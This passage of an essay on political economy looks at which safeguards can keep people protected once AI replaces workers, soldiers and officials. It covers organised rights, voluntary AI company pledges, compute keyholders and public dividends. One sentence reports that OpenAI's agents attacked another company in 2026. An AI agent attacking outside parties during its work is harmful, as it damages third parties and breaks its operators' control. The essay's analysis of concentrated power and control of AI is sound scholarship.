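Pensioners in less democratic countries provide a partial test. In January 2005, Russian pensioners blocked roads after the government replaced free transport and other benefits with small cash payments. The government then raised pensions, and many regions restored free or cheap travel. The protesters could not strike, and elections gave them little power over the president. But the authorities still relied on human police, many of whose parents or grandparents had lost the same benefits. Kindness and family loyalty may protect people who don't work, but they restrain a ruler most when he depends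 on people to carry out his orders.

### Rights that come with an organisation

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg studied whether governments respect the rights in their constitutions. They compared constitutional texts with measures of government behaviour around the world, and added survey experiments and case studies. Countries whose constitutions protected religious freedom, trade unions or political parties tended to respect those rights better. Chilton and Versteeg found no such pattern for rights that people mostly exercise alone, such as free speech and freedom from torture.

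Chilton and Versteeg's explanation fits Weingast's model. A church, union or party already has members, money and leaders, so it can notice a violation and organise a response. A person tortured by the police usually has no such group to defend him. The comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, because a country with strong unions is more likely to write union rights into its constitution. Chilton and Versteeg also found that organised groups often failed to stop a determined government, and they describe such rights as speed bumps that slow repression.

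Unions rely mainly on strikes, so automation could take away most of their power even if they kept their legal rights. Political parties would keep their power as long as elections mattered. Religious groups depend less on their members' work, and some have members inside the army and the government. It might therefore be worth creating organisations that don't depend on employment, such as an association of everyone who receives an AI dividend, with its own income and lawyers.

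### Voluntary promises about AI

Promises that AI companies make to the public have few outside defenders. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company writes for itself, used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge, and nobody outside the company had a legal right to object. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Levinson's reciprocity breaks down here because a company that doubts its rivals will stop has less reason to stop itself.

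The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies but is no easier to enforce. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Auditors might defend it because it would give them work, but they would be few and could depend on the companies for their fees.

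Companies sometimes restrain themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked another company, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI had its own security and reputation to protect. Such a motive can be strong, but it protects the public only while the company's interests match the public's.

### A test for any safeguard

Four questions help distinguish a self-reinforcing safeguard from one that exists only on paper. Who would defend it? What could they do? Would that still work if AI replaced workers, soldiers and officials? And who could disable the safeguard?

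| Safeguard | Who defends it | With what means | Do the means depend on human labour? | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vote | Voters, parties, elected politicians | Removing a government; strikes and protests if it ignores the result | Little while rulers obey elections, heavily if they don't | Whoever controls the electoral rules or the army |
| Eternity clause | Judges and opposition parties | Court rulings | Yes, because officials and police must carry out the rulings | Whoever chooses the judges |
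| Public fund | People who receive payments | Votes, lawsuits and the fund's shareholder votes | Partly, because the government must obey voters and courts | Whoever approves the payments or appoints the trustees |
| Personal shares | Owners and other investors | Lawsuits, and money for parties and campaigns | Less for the income, but courts still need enforcement | The government, the company through new shares, or owners who sell |
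| Control of compute | Keyholders and site operators | Refusing to let machines run | Little, until somebody breaks the locks or takes the sites | Whoever can replace the machines or coerce the keyholders |
| Treaty | Foreign governments | Withholding money, trade or chips; sending troops | Partly, if guarantors act because their own people press them | The guarantor by losing interest, or the ruler by leaving |

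Control of compute is the safeguard that works best when rulers no longer need human labour, but it has few natural defenders. Most people would never meet a keyholder or notice if the government replaced one. Millions of people would notice if a public fund stopped paying their dividend, but they might be unable to restore it. Alaskans noticed when their dividend shrank and could not reverse the cut.

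Combining keyholders with a public dividend might help. Suppose companies had to buy a licence from the keyholders for every very large computing job, and the fees funded a monthly dividend. A government that bypassed the keyholders would also stop a payment to every household. The public would then have a reason to defend the keyholders, and the keyholders would have a way to resist that didn't depend on anyone's job. The government could still promise to replace the dividend, so the arrangement would work better if people understood what they would give up by accepting.

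A government also should not be able to disable several safeguards with one action. If the same court decides disputes about a constitutional right, a fund with independent trustees and a law on shareholder votes, a government could defeat all three by replacing the court's judges.

### What to secure first

People should first secure the protections that help them win and keep the others. These are the elections and independent courts that belong in a constitution's top tier, the right to organise, and human command of the police and army. These rules do little economic harm, and people can agree fairly easily on what would violate them. Human command also ensures that someone can still refuse an order, which many other safeguards depend on.

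Dividends should start early too, even if small, because a constituency takes years to form. Renewable claims on new compute are also urgent while capacity is growing quickly.

Drago and Laine would put more effort into keeping people useful. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that institutions alone won't be stable, and that technology that helps people work alongside AI would give governments reasons to care about them even if no law required it. It would also give the public more than one election in which to respond. They admit that this can't last forever, but they think temporary solutions are still worth considering. But a company can earn more by replacing an employee than by assisting one, so companies may not choose the technology Drago and Laine want.

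They also propose banning AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as company directors. The ban would be easy to adopt now because hardly anyone would lose by it. It would keep a person at the top of each company who could be held responsible, though that person might simply approve whatever an AI system recommended. They propose speeding up courts and legislatures too. A ruling that takes two years would be little use against a government that could automate its police in six months.

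### When a safeguard protects the wrong thing

A safeguard that creates its own defenders can be very hard to remove if it turns out to be a mistake. Before the American Civil War, politicians kept the numbers of slave and free states in balance, which gave the South a veto in the Senate. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that this made the national government's promise not to harm slavery believable. Northerners mostly avoided attacking slavery because they knew they would fail. This self-reinforcing safeguard effectively protected the ownership of human beings.

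Each time the United States expanded, politicians also had to decide how to extend the balance between free and slave states. They managed it in 1820 and 1850 but failed after that, and Weingast treats this failure as the proximate cause of the breakdown of 1860–61. A safeguard for AI would face the same problem whenever companies developed a kind of system that its drafters had not foreseen.

AI policy could also create the wrong defenders. If a licensing law allowed only a few companies to train powerful models, those companies would profit from it and lobby to keep it, even after better safety methods had made it unnecessary. A dividend that depended on AI profits might turn the public against safety rules that reduced those profits.

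One precaution is to build constituencies around general procedures and broad payments instead of particular technologies or companies. Another is to require regular reviews. Every ten years, for example, voters could change how a dividend worked, with payments continuing unchanged unless they agreed on something else. If payments stopped automatically at each review, a government that wanted to end them would only have to prevent agreement.
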